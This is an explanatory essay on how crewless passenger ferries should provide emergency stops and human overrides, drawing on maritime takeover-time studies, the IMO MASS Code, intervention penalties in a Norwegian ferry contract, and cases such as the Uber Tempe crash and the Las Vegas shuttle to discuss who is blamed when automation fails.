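Designers have to weigh the harm from a button that nobody presses against the harm from needless presses. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that a stop would then prevent, and C the harm caused by a needless stop. On average, pressing is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a needless stop throws people to the floor and leaves the ferry adrift, so that C is a quarter of B. Passengers should then press only if they think the danger is at least 20% likely to be real. If a needless stop means a gentle halt and a short delay, C might be a hundredth of B, and a 1% chance is enough. These figures are invented, and no passenger will do the calculation, but the example shows that if a designer makes the stop gentler, passengers who are unsure can press without guilt and will usually be right to do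 so.

A harmless stop is also more tempting to press as a prank. On the example ferry, the main harm from a prank would be that nobody watches the operator's other two boats while she deals with it. Frequent false alarms could also teach her to dismiss real ones. A cover over the button, a camera and a voice that answers immediately should deter most pranks without slowing down a frightened passenger much. Making the button hard to find or reach would hinder frightened passengers as much as pranksters.

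No passenger ferry has yet sailed without crew for long enough to show how often people would misuse an emergency stop or fail to use it. Until there are figures, there is a stronger case for easy access, because failing to stop when necessary can kill someone, while a needless stop delays the ferry by only minutes if it can hold its position.

Everyone on board should be able to stop the ferry, including children and people who don't speak the local language. A stop button does not put passengers in control of the ferry. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher quoted in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, says that control is "not just a symbolic emergency button". The ferry company cannot count the passengers' button as part of its supervision, or employ fewer operators because of it.

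### A specification for the example ferry

The example ferry needs four controls, and passengers can use the first three. The fourth cuts power to the thrusters, which can be the wrong choice in a current, so only automatic sensors and people who know what will happen next should be able to trigger it.

| Control | With the shore link working | With the shore link down |
|---|---|---|
| Call button | Opens a voice and text line to the operator, and the ferry carries on | Connects to a rescue service over a separate radio or mobile channel |
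| Stop request | The ferry eases off, and the operator has 5 seconds to refuse before it stops and holds | The ferry stops and holds without waiting |
| Emergency stop, under a hinged cover | The ferry brakes and holds, and nobody can refuse | The same |
| Propulsion cut-off | The operator, rescuers or automatic sensors remove power from the thrusters | Rescuers and sensors can still do so |

#### The call button

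Most problems on a 12-passenger ferry do not require it to stop. Someone may feel ill, smell smoke or be afraid of another passenger, and in each case it might be best to reach the quay quickly. If the only control on the wall were a stop button, people would press it to get someone's attention. The call button should therefore be the largest control and the easiest to find.

#### The stop request and its time limit

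When a passenger requests a stop, the operator can use what she knows to decide how to respond. She may see a tug coming up behind, for example, and clear its path first. If she doesn't respond because she is busy with another boat, the passenger's boat has to stop by default, as on a train, because her silence gives the passenger no reason to think the danger has passed.

The railway's 10 seconds would be too long. If the ferry kept its speed while waiting and a passenger pressed the button when the grey kayak was 45 metres ahead, the ferry would still hit it at 1.9 metres per second. With a limit of 5 seconds, the ferry would stop after 36 metres. Easing off the thrust as soon as the request arrives would shorten this to about 21 metres on the drag figures used earlier, no further than if the ferry had gone into reverse at once. Keeping a little thrust for steering would add a few metres.

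Five seconds is too short for the operator to take over the steering, but she only has to accept or refuse the stop request. Many requests will go unanswered and the ferry will stop, which is acceptable as long as it stops gently. While the ferry is boarding or leaving a berth, the request should take effect immediately, as it does on a train at a platform, because someone may be caught between the hull and the quay.

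#### The emergency stop

The emergency stop is for a passenger who cannot wait 5 seconds, or whose request the operator has refused despite a swimmer under the bow. It needs its own wiring to a simple controller that can brake the boat and hold it in place, so that it still works if the navigation software has failed. The propellers should stay still if a sensor detects or a caller reports someone in the water nearby. The ferry can play a one-word warning to hold on before it brakes hard, provided this doesn't delay the stop.

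Holding position is a poor choice in a shipping lane. A passenger can't judge that, so the crossing plan has to allow for a passenger stopping the ferry there. The ferry should enter the lane only when the gap in traffic is long enough for it to stop and for someone to deal with the situation.

A hinged cover over the stop button prevents accidental presses by a rucksack or a toddler, but lifting the cover and pressing the button takes two movements, and ISO 13850 asks for a single action. A raised collar around the button could avoid this conflict, because it blocks a passing elbow but still lets a hand press the button directly. A cover deters pranks better, so trials with passengers should decide between the two.

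The button stays in once pressed, and pulling it out does not restart the ferry. The operator must look at the cabin and the surrounding water, speak to the passengers and then give a separate start command. She also needs a way to release the button from shore, with an automatic record of when and why she did so. Otherwise a passenger who held it in could keep the other 11 in the harbour indefinitely. Remote release departs from the standard's rule that someone must release the device itself, but a train driver has a similar power once the train has stopped.

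#### Telling passengers what is happening

Passengers need to know within a second or two of pressing a button that it worked. If the boat takes 12 seconds to stop, they may at first think the button failed, and press everything else on the wall or try to open a door. A screen and a voice should report that the ferry is stopping, then that it is holding its position, and whether the operator has seen the alarm. If the operator refuses a request, she should say why. Herrmann likewise wants the start and end of an intervention to be clear to everyone it affects, which on a ferry includes passengers who didn't press anything.

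The labels must also be accurate. If a control marked "stop" only sends a message, a passenger who presses it could wait for the vessel to stop instead of shouting a warning to the kayaker, which might have helped.

#### Reach, force and language

If everyone is to have access to a stop control, everyone must be physically able to work it. American accessibility standards provide a benchmark. A control should be no more than 48 inches (122 centimetres) above the floor and should work with one hand, without pinching or twisting, using no more than 5 pounds of force (22 newtons). Many industrial stop buttons need more force than that, and a stiff cover alone could exceed the limit. The ferry should have a set of controls at each end of the cabin and another beside the wheelchair space, so that nobody has to cross a moving deck to reach one.

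Raised symbols help blind passengers tell the three controls apart. Deaf passengers need the text line and the screen, and visitors need pictures and a choice of languages. The company should test these features with these passengers before the service opens.

#### When the shore link fails

If the link fails, the operator can neither refuse a stop request nor answer a call. The ferry should enter its fallback state by itself after a short interruption, but a passenger may press a button before then. Stop requests should therefore take effect without the usual waiting period as soon as the ferry detects the fault, and the screen should show passengers that the control room is out of contact. The emergency stop doesn't use the link, so it works as before.

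The thrusters drain the battery during a long hold, so the ferry needs enough reserve power to stay in place until a rescue boat arrives, and the company needs an agreement with someone who will send that boat. If the link comes back first, the ferry should stay where it is until the operator has checked the cabin and the water and given a new start command.

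## What does it take for a human override to work in time?

Anyone on the example ferry can press the emergency stop, because the designers decided in advance what the boat would do next. In an override, the remote operator steers the ferry herself with no planned response to rely on, so the safety of the crossing depends on her skill and how well she understands what is happening in the harbour.

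Suppose a motorboat is heading straight for the ferry. The operator can stop the ferry with one decision, but to steer clear she has to judge the motorboat's course, guess whether its skipper has seen the ferry, choose a side and a speed, and allow for the current and whatever lies beyond the turn. Under the collision regulations, two power-driven vessels meeting head-on should each turn to starboard. If she turns to port and the other skipper follows the rule, both boats head for the same water. She also has to keep steering until she can safely hand the ferry back to its software.

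### What the MASS Code requires of an override

IMO's MASS Code doesn't apply to the ferry, but its provisions on overrides make a useful checklist. Under the Code, a person should be able to override the navigation system from any place where someone can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate and independent of the systems it controls, and it should give control immediately. Independence matters because the software may be the reason for the override, and a joystick won't help if its commands pass through a route planner that has frozen.

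The 2024 draft, which Christensen and colleagues quote, required a navigation system "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted clause drops "at all times" and instead specifies where the system can be overridden. Under another provision, which partly makes up for this, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without putting the task at risk, which is demanding for someone watching three ferries.

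The Code also calls for the person to have ample time and sufficient information to establish situational awareness before taking responsibility. It defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the vessel's state, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. It doesn't specify how many seconds are ample.

The control has to respond immediately, but the person using it needs time to react. An override can therefore work in time only if the alert comes early or the vessel does something safe while the person reacts. A builder who overlooks this could pass every technical test with a joystick that responds in a tenth of a second, but leave the operator too little time to read the alert before using it.

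Under the Code's principle of controllability, the software should give operators the means to:

- interpret the situation from accurate, timely and unambiguous information
- check at any time whether the system is working properly
- take over, adjust or override it quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption
- give it instructions and receive clear confirmation.

On the ferry, the second of these could be as simple as a coloured outline on the screen around every object the software has detected. If the operator sees a grey kayak with no outline, she knows the ferry may not avoid it.

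The remaining rules concern the transfer of control. Only one location may have control at a time, and displays in the control room and on board must both show which one. The two locations must share all necessary information, the vessel must stay under control during the switch, and a transfer must still be possible if the control room is failing. Without these rules, an attendant at an onboard helm and an operator ashore might steer against each other, or each might assume that the other was steering.

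The single-location rule should not disable the ferry passengers' emergency stop. Pressing it stops the ferry without transferring steering control to the cabin, and it needs to work even while the operator is at the joystick.

### How long people need

There is little evidence on takeover times at sea. Christensen and colleagues cite what they call the first experimental results for highly automated inland vessels, by Shyshova and others (2024). These suggest that a takeover may well last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. A real harbour adds glare, radio calls and other traffic, so a ferry company should treat 20 seconds as close to a minimum. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues point out in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that figures of around 20 seconds also assume the person is already in the control room.

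In one study, researchers treated an ordinary merchant ship as "autonomous" from its master's point of view, since the master may be resting in a cabin until a junior officer calls for help. They asked 47 masters about such calls in an online questionnaire, and 38 had answered emergency calls, on average about 11 times in their careers.

The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. Experience made practically no difference to the estimates. Nine masters, most of whom had last served on container ships, estimated 5 minutes for an emergency. A container ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

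The masters also recalled how long they had before it would have been too late. In their most recent emergency, they had 10.3 minutes on average and took 3.2 to respond. In their most stressful one, they had 8.1 minutes and took 3.1. Wróbel and colleagues suggest they responded about as quickly in both, despite having less time in the second, because a master learns how urgent the problem is only on reaching the bridge. A remote operator could do better if each alert showed how many seconds remained.

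The masters had minutes to spare on average, but the average doesn't show whether some calls came too late. Masters most often chose collision avoidance as the most stressful call, even though they are usually the best navigators on board. Wróbel and colleagues take this as a sign that officers may have called them too late.

Masters found the officer's handover more useful than the bridge alarms for understanding the problem. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the handover as effective and 18 rated the alarms as effective, while 11 found the alarms ineffective. An operator who takes over from software has no officer to ask. The sample was small and the answers relied on memory, so the exact minutes matter less than the difference between handovers and alarms. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console doesn't have to make.

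Another controlled experiment, by Veitch and others (2024), is more directly relevant to the example ferry. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one. Having less time, for instance 20 seconds instead of 60, also made a material difference to the outcome, and both effects were larger for operators without decision-support software. The example ferry's operator supervises three boats and may often have less than 60 seconds to act in the harbour.

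### A budget of 30 seconds

A time budget compares the time available with the time that each step takes. Suppose the ferry's sensors detect the motorboat 180 metres ahead and immediately alert the operator. Each boat is moving at 3 metres per second, so they close at 6:

time available = 180 / 6 = 30 seconds

Suppose an operator has 30 seconds to stop a ferry. If she needs 20 seconds to take over and the ferry then needs 10 seconds of braking, she has no margin, and the control system's 2-second response delay makes the stop too late.

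This sum leaves out the motorboat's movement after the ferry stops. The table follows both boats, using the earlier stopping figures. It assumes that the motorboat holds its course and speed, that both boats are in the same current, and that their lengths don't matter.

| | Operator takes over, then stops the ferry | Ferry starts stopping at once, while the operator takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at 20 s, when the operator has control | 60 m, with the ferry at full speed | 99 m, with the ferry already stopped |
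| When the ferry stops | At 32 s, 3 m from the motorboat | At 12 s, 123 m from the motorboat |
| When the motorboat reaches the ferry | At 33 s | At 53 s |
| Time the operator has had control by then | 13 s | 33 s |

An immediate stop gives the operator 20 more seconds in control, but it leaves the ferry in the motorboat's path. She still has to sound the horn, call the skipper or move the ferry aside.

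Steering clear after a 20-second takeover would hardly be easier than stopping. If the ferry turns 30 degrees off course, it moves sideways at 1.5 metres per second, so it needs nearly 7 seconds to gain 10 metres of room. The response delay, the time the boat takes to turn and those 7 seconds together take up almost all of the 10 seconds she has left.

Designers can give the operator more time in advance. With sensors that detect the motorboat at 252 metres, she would have 42 seconds, enough for the takeover, a 12-second stop and 10 seconds in reserve. The ferry could instead travel at half speed in busy water. The boats would then close at 4.5 metres per second, giving her 40 seconds, and the ferry would also stop sooner. The grey kayak appears only 45 metres ahead, which leaves 15 seconds, less than the takeover alone requires. An operator who has to wait for an alert cannot prevent that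 collision, so the ferry has to begin stopping by itself, or someone on board has to stop it.

### Delay, confusion and lack of practice

#### Latency

Latency is the delay that a communication link adds. The operator sees where the ferry was a moment ago, and her command arrives a moment after she gives it. If the signal takes half a second in each direction, the ferry moves 3 metres between an event and the ferry's first response to her command, and the gap to the motorboat shrinks by 6 metres. The delay matters little for a stop but more for steering, which requires constant small corrections. If she corrects for a swing that the ferry has already finished, she may start a new one. A steady delay is easier to allow for than a changing one.

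The Code sets no maximum latency. The link should be adequate for safe operation, taking latency into account, and someone has to monitor its performance against stated requirements. If performance gets worse, the vessel may have to enter a fallback state. The Code also requires a priority order for data when capacity drops, so the operator's commands could go ahead of the cabin video. When the link is slow, the operator might do better without a joystick, using simple orders that the ferry can carry out by itself, such as "hold here" or "move 20 metres to starboard".

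#### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode but it is in another. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off its course. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the position from course and speed. The autopilot followed these estimates while the officers thought they were looking at satellite positions.

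Overrides can also create confusion about who controls what. If the operator takes over the ferry's heading and leaves the speed to the software, she may later think she controls both. She might also steer one ferry past an obstacle, turn to another screen and forget that the first ferry still needs her commands. Under the Code, remote operators should know which systems they can control and where control currently lies. During a partial override, the display should show this separately for steering and speed. The ferry should also require her to hand control back deliberately, and hold its position if she stops responding before she does.

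#### Lack of practice

Takeovers become rarer as the software improves. An operator who supervises 60 crossings per shift and takes over on one in 500 would steer a ferry about once every eight shifts, probably in a situation the software couldn't handle. Wróbel and colleagues note that people supervise highly automated systems poorly because their minds drift when they aren't needed.

The Code calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, and for training and drills for remote operators. An operator can practise responding to a fire or a jammed thruster in a simulator as often as necessary. She also needs quiet crossings on the real ferry to learn how it handles in that harbour's wind and current. The company has to schedule both kinds of practice regularly, because she won't get it from the normal running of a reliable ferry.

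### When several vessels need help at once

Suppose each of the operator's three ferries needs her full attention 2% of the time, at random. When one ferry calls for help, the chance that at least one of the other two already needs her is:

1 − 0.98² = about 4%

One call in 25 would therefore reach an operator who is already busy. The percentage is invented, and assuming that calls arrive at random is too optimistic, because fog, a squall, a radio network failure or a fault in shared software affects all the ferries at once. Under the Code, an abnormal situation that affects more than one vessel should count as an alarm.

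Under the Code, screens that cover several vessels should also sort alerts by vessel and let the operator pass one vessel's alerts to another workstation. During an emergency alarm, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the alarm is over. The example ferry would need a second qualified person to take responsibility for the other two boats. The Norwegian plans for cargo ships include a second shore crew for this purpose. The second person also needs time to understand the situation, so a colleague on call at home would be too late for most harbour emergencies.

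The ferry company could also reduce the need for help. When the operator takes over one ferry, any at the quay could stay there, and one already crossing could slow down or finish its trip if the way is clear. Losing a few departures is cheaper than paying someone to sit idle, but passengers would wait longer. This would work only if the ferry under way can operate safely without the operator.

Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels reliably in realistic conditions. The Norwegian trial with three cargo ships doesn't demonstrate this, because it covered only their machinery. An operator of passenger ferries should start with one person per ferry until it can show that one person can reliably supervise more.

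### Can the vessel buy time for the human?

Christensen and colleagues designed their system of vision-language models for the interval between an alert and a human override. A fast monitor that needs little computation runs continuously and detects scenes that differ from those the vessel has encountered before. When it detects one, it alerts the operator and triggers a slower model, which interprets the scene and selects from a set of short, pre-checked manoeuvres. The vessel follows that selection until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

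This sequence fits the time available. If the operator needs 20 seconds, a model that responds in under 10 leaves at least half of that time for the ferry to make a useful movement. In the motorboat example, though, the gap between the boats would shrink by up to 60 metres before the ferry did anything. The ferry should begin slowing as soon as the monitor raises the alert, then use the model's response to decide where to go next. Some robots freeze and wait for a person, which is simpler, but holding position is not always enough on the water, as the motorboat example shows.

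The proposal also has to fit the Code's rule that the master must approve any change to the voyage plan. Christensen and colleagues address this by having the vessel depart briefly from the plan without changing it. This is a sensible reading of the rule, since requiring permission to avoid a burning boat would defeat the rule's purpose. A cautious authority might still ask the master to approve the set of manoeuvres before the voyage.

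The evidence has larger gaps. The system relies on a camera alone, so darkness and fog would limit it. If the monitor misses a hazard, it raises no alert and starts no manoeuvre. The system can therefore help with strange sights but may do nothing about a grey kayak that the camera barely picks up. Christensen and colleagues present the system as a step towards one operator supervising many vessels, but their tests involved only one vessel, and whether the system makes such supervision safe remains untested.

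A cautious manoeuvre can also cause problems for the person taking over. She may be preparing to pass the motorboat on one side when the ferry is already turning to the other. The screen should show the chosen manoeuvre, the reason for it and the time left before it ends. If the system gives each operator another 20 seconds, a company may be tempted to give her more ferries, which would leave her as short of time as before.

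### When a contract counts interventions

An operator with enough time and skill to take over may still hesitate if doing so costs her employer money. Researchers have raised this concern about the Norwegian route between Lavik and Oppedal, for which Fjord1 has ordered four self-steering ferries. Each has room for 399 passengers and 120 cars, according to The Motorship's *Fjord1 to operate four autonomous ferries on domestic service*. The contract also requires a control centre on land (Ferry Shipping News, 2024).

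In their opinion piece in Teknisk Ukeblad, the researchers write that Fjord1 must log every human intervention in the automated functions. They give these minimum targets for operation without any intervention:

| | From 2027 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures | 10% | 80% |
| Consecutive days | 5 | 20 |

If Fjord1 falls too far short, the road authority deducts 12 million kroner from its payment. The researchers say the deduction grows every year and could total 240 million kroner over the contract.

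The authority's tender rules, Statens vegvesen's *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (2024), support the researchers' account in outline. Bidders had to state which functions would be working on each ferry by 1 January of each year, and a company that breaks these commitments faces sanctions. The rules leave the sanction model to an annex and give no targets or sums for it, so the figures come from the researchers' account.

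The tender also rewarded automation before the contract began. Out of 100 points, price was worth 60, automation 30 and feasibility 10. The automation points were split into 10 for navigation, 10 for the vessel's technical functions, 5 for loading, and 5 for evacuation and firefighting. A bidder whose price was 10% above the lowest lost 6 points, fewer than the 10 available for automated navigation. The assessors looked for the least possible human intervention, but they also considered how robust each solution was and how well the control centre could monitor and steer the ferries.

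#### Why the authority wants fewer interventions

Statens vegvesen, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, spends about 3.2 billion kroner a year on ferry services. It wanted the Lavik–Oppedal contract to spur new technology and new ways of running ferries. Its earlier invitation to the industry, *Tidlig invitasjon Dialogkonferanse digitalisering og automatisering i ferjedriften* (2021), listed value for money, lower emissions and the national goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries in transport. The agency was looking for steps too large for companies to attempt under ordinary contracts but small enough to attempt under this one.

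In Fjord1's announcement of the contract, the authority's ferry director, Dag Hole, recalled that the authority had already used its buying power on the same route to bring in zero-emission ferries. Paying for results makes sense for a public buyer, since a company could otherwise collect money for automation that its crews never use.

#### How a penalty could delay an override

The researchers accept that the authority wants to push companies towards better technology, and they expect everyone to intervene in obvious danger, whatever the consequences. They worry about doubtful cases, in which a captain or operator only senses that something is wrong. They argue that a penalty makes people less willing to take control, and that crews should be encouraged to intervene. They also note that captains lose skill without practice, but each practice session at the controls would count against the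 targets.

The evidence that the targets for automation delay overrides is only indirect, because the new ferries are not yet in service. In earlier research, the researchers found that crews felt pressure from ferry contracts and sometimes sailed a little faster to keep to the timetable. The penalty also falls on the company, and a good manager could shield crews from it.

The size of the effect depends on which target is hardest to meet. At first, Fjord1 could have interventions on 90% of departures and still meet the departure target. The requirement for consecutive days is much stricter. Suppose a ferry makes 30 crossings a day and someone intervenes on one crossing in 200. It completes 99.5% of its crossings untouched, far above the 80% target. But a 20-day run contains 600 crossings, and the chance that nobody intervenes on any of them is:

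0.995⁶⁰⁰ = about 5%

These figures are illustrative, and the real difficulty depends on how the contract counts a run and how many attempts the company gets. But the pressure not to intervene would be greatest late in a run. A captain who feels uneasy on the nineteenth day could wipe out almost three weeks of the company's progress by touching the controls, when the ferry might have docked safely without help.

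The authority could keep its incentive and remove most of this pressure. It could exclude drills and any intervention the crew made for safety, without requiring them to prove afterwards that the danger was real. It could also base payments on how often the software requests help or leaves its operational envelope, and use the log of human interventions only for learning. A company might then set its software to request help less often, so the authority would need to test the alerts itself. Engineers and inspectors can work on that problem between crossings, whereas a penalty on interventions puts pressure on a captain who is approaching a quay.

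## Does having a stop button make a person answerable?

A captain who hesitates to take over because it would cost the company money and an attendant who stood beside a stop button without pressing it may both have to explain themselves later. It is reasonable to question anyone who had such a control, but blaming them requires a further argument.

### The argument from the button

Suppose the example ferry carries an attendant, who is standing next to the emergency stop when the ferry hits a grey kayak. The case against him is that his job included stopping the ferry, and he could have pressed the button but did not. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown can't defend himself by saying he never pushed anyone under. His role makes it wrong for him to do nothing, even if it would not be wrong for a stranger on the beach.

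Others also relied on the attendant. The company sent the ferry out, and the authority approved the service, partly because someone on board could stop the ferry. If he faces no consequences for failing to stop it, that safeguard was only nominal.

The argument for holding someone answerable because they had a stop button depends on what duties they accepted and what they could have done. A passenger sitting near the button has accepted no duty to use it, while an attendant has perhaps accepted only the duties that the company explained. Macfarlane, one of the specialists Andrews interviewed, similarly asks whether people who write a vessel's algorithms know what they are signing up to.

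"Could have pressed it" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the attendant could reach the button, or that he could have realised in time that he needed to press it. Calvert and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Boeing Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots had their hands on the controls, but they did not know that the aircraft had a new automatic control system and failed to counter it.

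The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that it is unfair to punish people who lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to do what the law required. On this view, it is fair to punish an attendant who had a stop button within reach only if the attendant also had a fair chance to avoid the harm.

### The moral crumple zone

People often blame an operator before asking whether they had a chance to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

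One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, in 1979. After a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

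Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

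Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that people stopped looking for causes once they had found those mistakes. She also thinks the way authorities approve automation encourages this. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. A maritime authority could create the same problem by approving a ferry's software on the assumption that a remote operator will always respond within 20 seconds.

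Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a few famous cases and their coverage, mostly in the American press, so it shows how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does.

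### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was steering itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob that switched the automation off. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

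| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back its brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
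| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Starts to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just make it less severe.

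#### What the operator did

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction just before the crash. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages on a company phone.

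The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the same route 73 times, and company policy banned phone use at the wheel. The argument from the button is strong in her case because she had accepted the role and had a fair chance to prevent the death.

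#### What the company did

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The built-in system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

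A camera in the car filmed the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that usually works.

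#### Who was prosecuted

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged nobody else. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

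Elish discussed the case before the NTSB published its full findings, when it was less clear what Vasquez, the operator, had been looking at. The later evidence makes her a poor example of someone with little control. But the moral crumple zone still describes how the criminal law treated the case, because it punished only the person in the driver's seat. Her distraction justified blaming her, but it did not excuse the managers who had removed her colleague, disabled the other brakes and left the recordings unwatched.

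### A stop without steering

#### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, the first day of a public driverless shuttle service in Las Vegas, a shuttle approached a lorry that was reversing into an alley. The shuttle, built by the French company Navya and run by the transport company Keolis, slowed down by itself. When the shuttle was a few metres from the lorry, its attendant pressed an emergency stop button and it halted. The lorry kept moving and hit the shuttle at low speed, but nobody was hurt.

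By then, the shuttle needed to move. A journalist on board wrote that there were about 20 feet (6 metres) of empty road behind it. The attendant could have driven it by hand, but only with a portable controller that Keolis kept in a closed storage space. By the time he fetched it and switched to manual control, the lorry would have reached them. The safety board attributed the collision to the lorry driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop further back. It said a contributing factor was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis afterwards made sure its attendants had the controller to hand.

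A trained person on board had both a stop button and a manual control, but he could use only one of them in time, and he used it. Saying only that he had both would be misleading.

Police cited the lorry driver. Elish suggests that other road users can also end up in the moral crumple zone. Google's early self-driving cars were involved in a surprising number of rear-end collisions, and Google attributed nearly all its cars' accidents to human drivers. She thinks the cars may have driven in ways those drivers did not anticipate. In a harbour, a kayaker who expects the ferry to behave as if someone were at the helm could take the blame in the same way.

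#### Tesla's monitors

Tesla gave its employees a similar role when it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. A monitor sat in the front passenger seat, away from the pedals, and could order the car to stop or pull over. Passengers filmed monitors keeping a finger on the door-release button, apparently because it could also stop the car. In September 2025, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that included motorways, where stopping in a lane can be more dangerous than continuing. In January 2026, it began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, while other cars still carried one.

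A monitor in the passenger seat could prevent a slow collision with something ahead, but could do little about a car approaching from the side. When the service opened, Texas traffic law treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. This protected the monitor from a speeding ticket, but did not settle whom the public or a jury would blame after a death.

Tesla had earlier placed responsibility firmly on drivers. Elish recounts that in 2015 the company proposed having the driver approve each automated lane change by using the turn signal. Such an approval records a human decision, even if the human barely looked. A ferry company could do the same by asking its operator to click "accept" before each departure.

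### Blame in the control room

Remote operators of vessels face the same risk. The BOAUT research project examined how well an operator ashore could detect dangerous behaviour by an autonomous vessel in time to correct it, partly through trials with maritime practitioners. According to the University of York, the project identified three topics that need more attention, including how people could unfairly blame remote operators when automation breaks down. This concern arose from the trials and is not a finding about actual accidents.

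An operator's job is to catch what the automation misses, so after any accident it looks as though she missed something. Her successful interventions attract less attention because no accident follows.

Such blame is likely when there is what da Luz describes as a capability gap, in which a person's duties exceed their practical means. The example ferry's operator must be able to judge whether the software's output is reliable in the present conditions, even if she does not follow every step of its calculations, and she may be unable to do so. She may also get the right information too late because of a slow link or a badly designed screen. Or she may be unsure whether she can halt a service without asking the duty manager, a problem that grows when one centre runs several ships.

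An inspector can find a capability gap before an accident by asking the operator to show how she would stop a ferry that had failed to detect a kayak, whereas a moral crumple zone appears only afterwards, when people are looking for someone to blame. Da Luz expects the voluntary MASS Code to influence what authorities and the industry regard as reasonable. A company that ignores the Code's provisions on time and information may therefore find it harder to argue that its operator was at fault.

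### Should a master answer for everything?

Traditionally, a ship's master is answerable for the ship, which avoids these questions. In the strictest form of this rule, the master answers for whatever happens on board, whether or not it was their fault.

There is a good case for making the master answer for harm whatever the cause. Everyone knows before the voyage who will have to answer, and nobody can shift the blame to a committee. The master also has a strong reason to check the equipment, train the crew and refuse to sail if something is wrong. After an accident, investigators have a particular person to question. Neil Salter, the other specialist in Andrews, says investigators ask what information was available to those involved and what they did with it.

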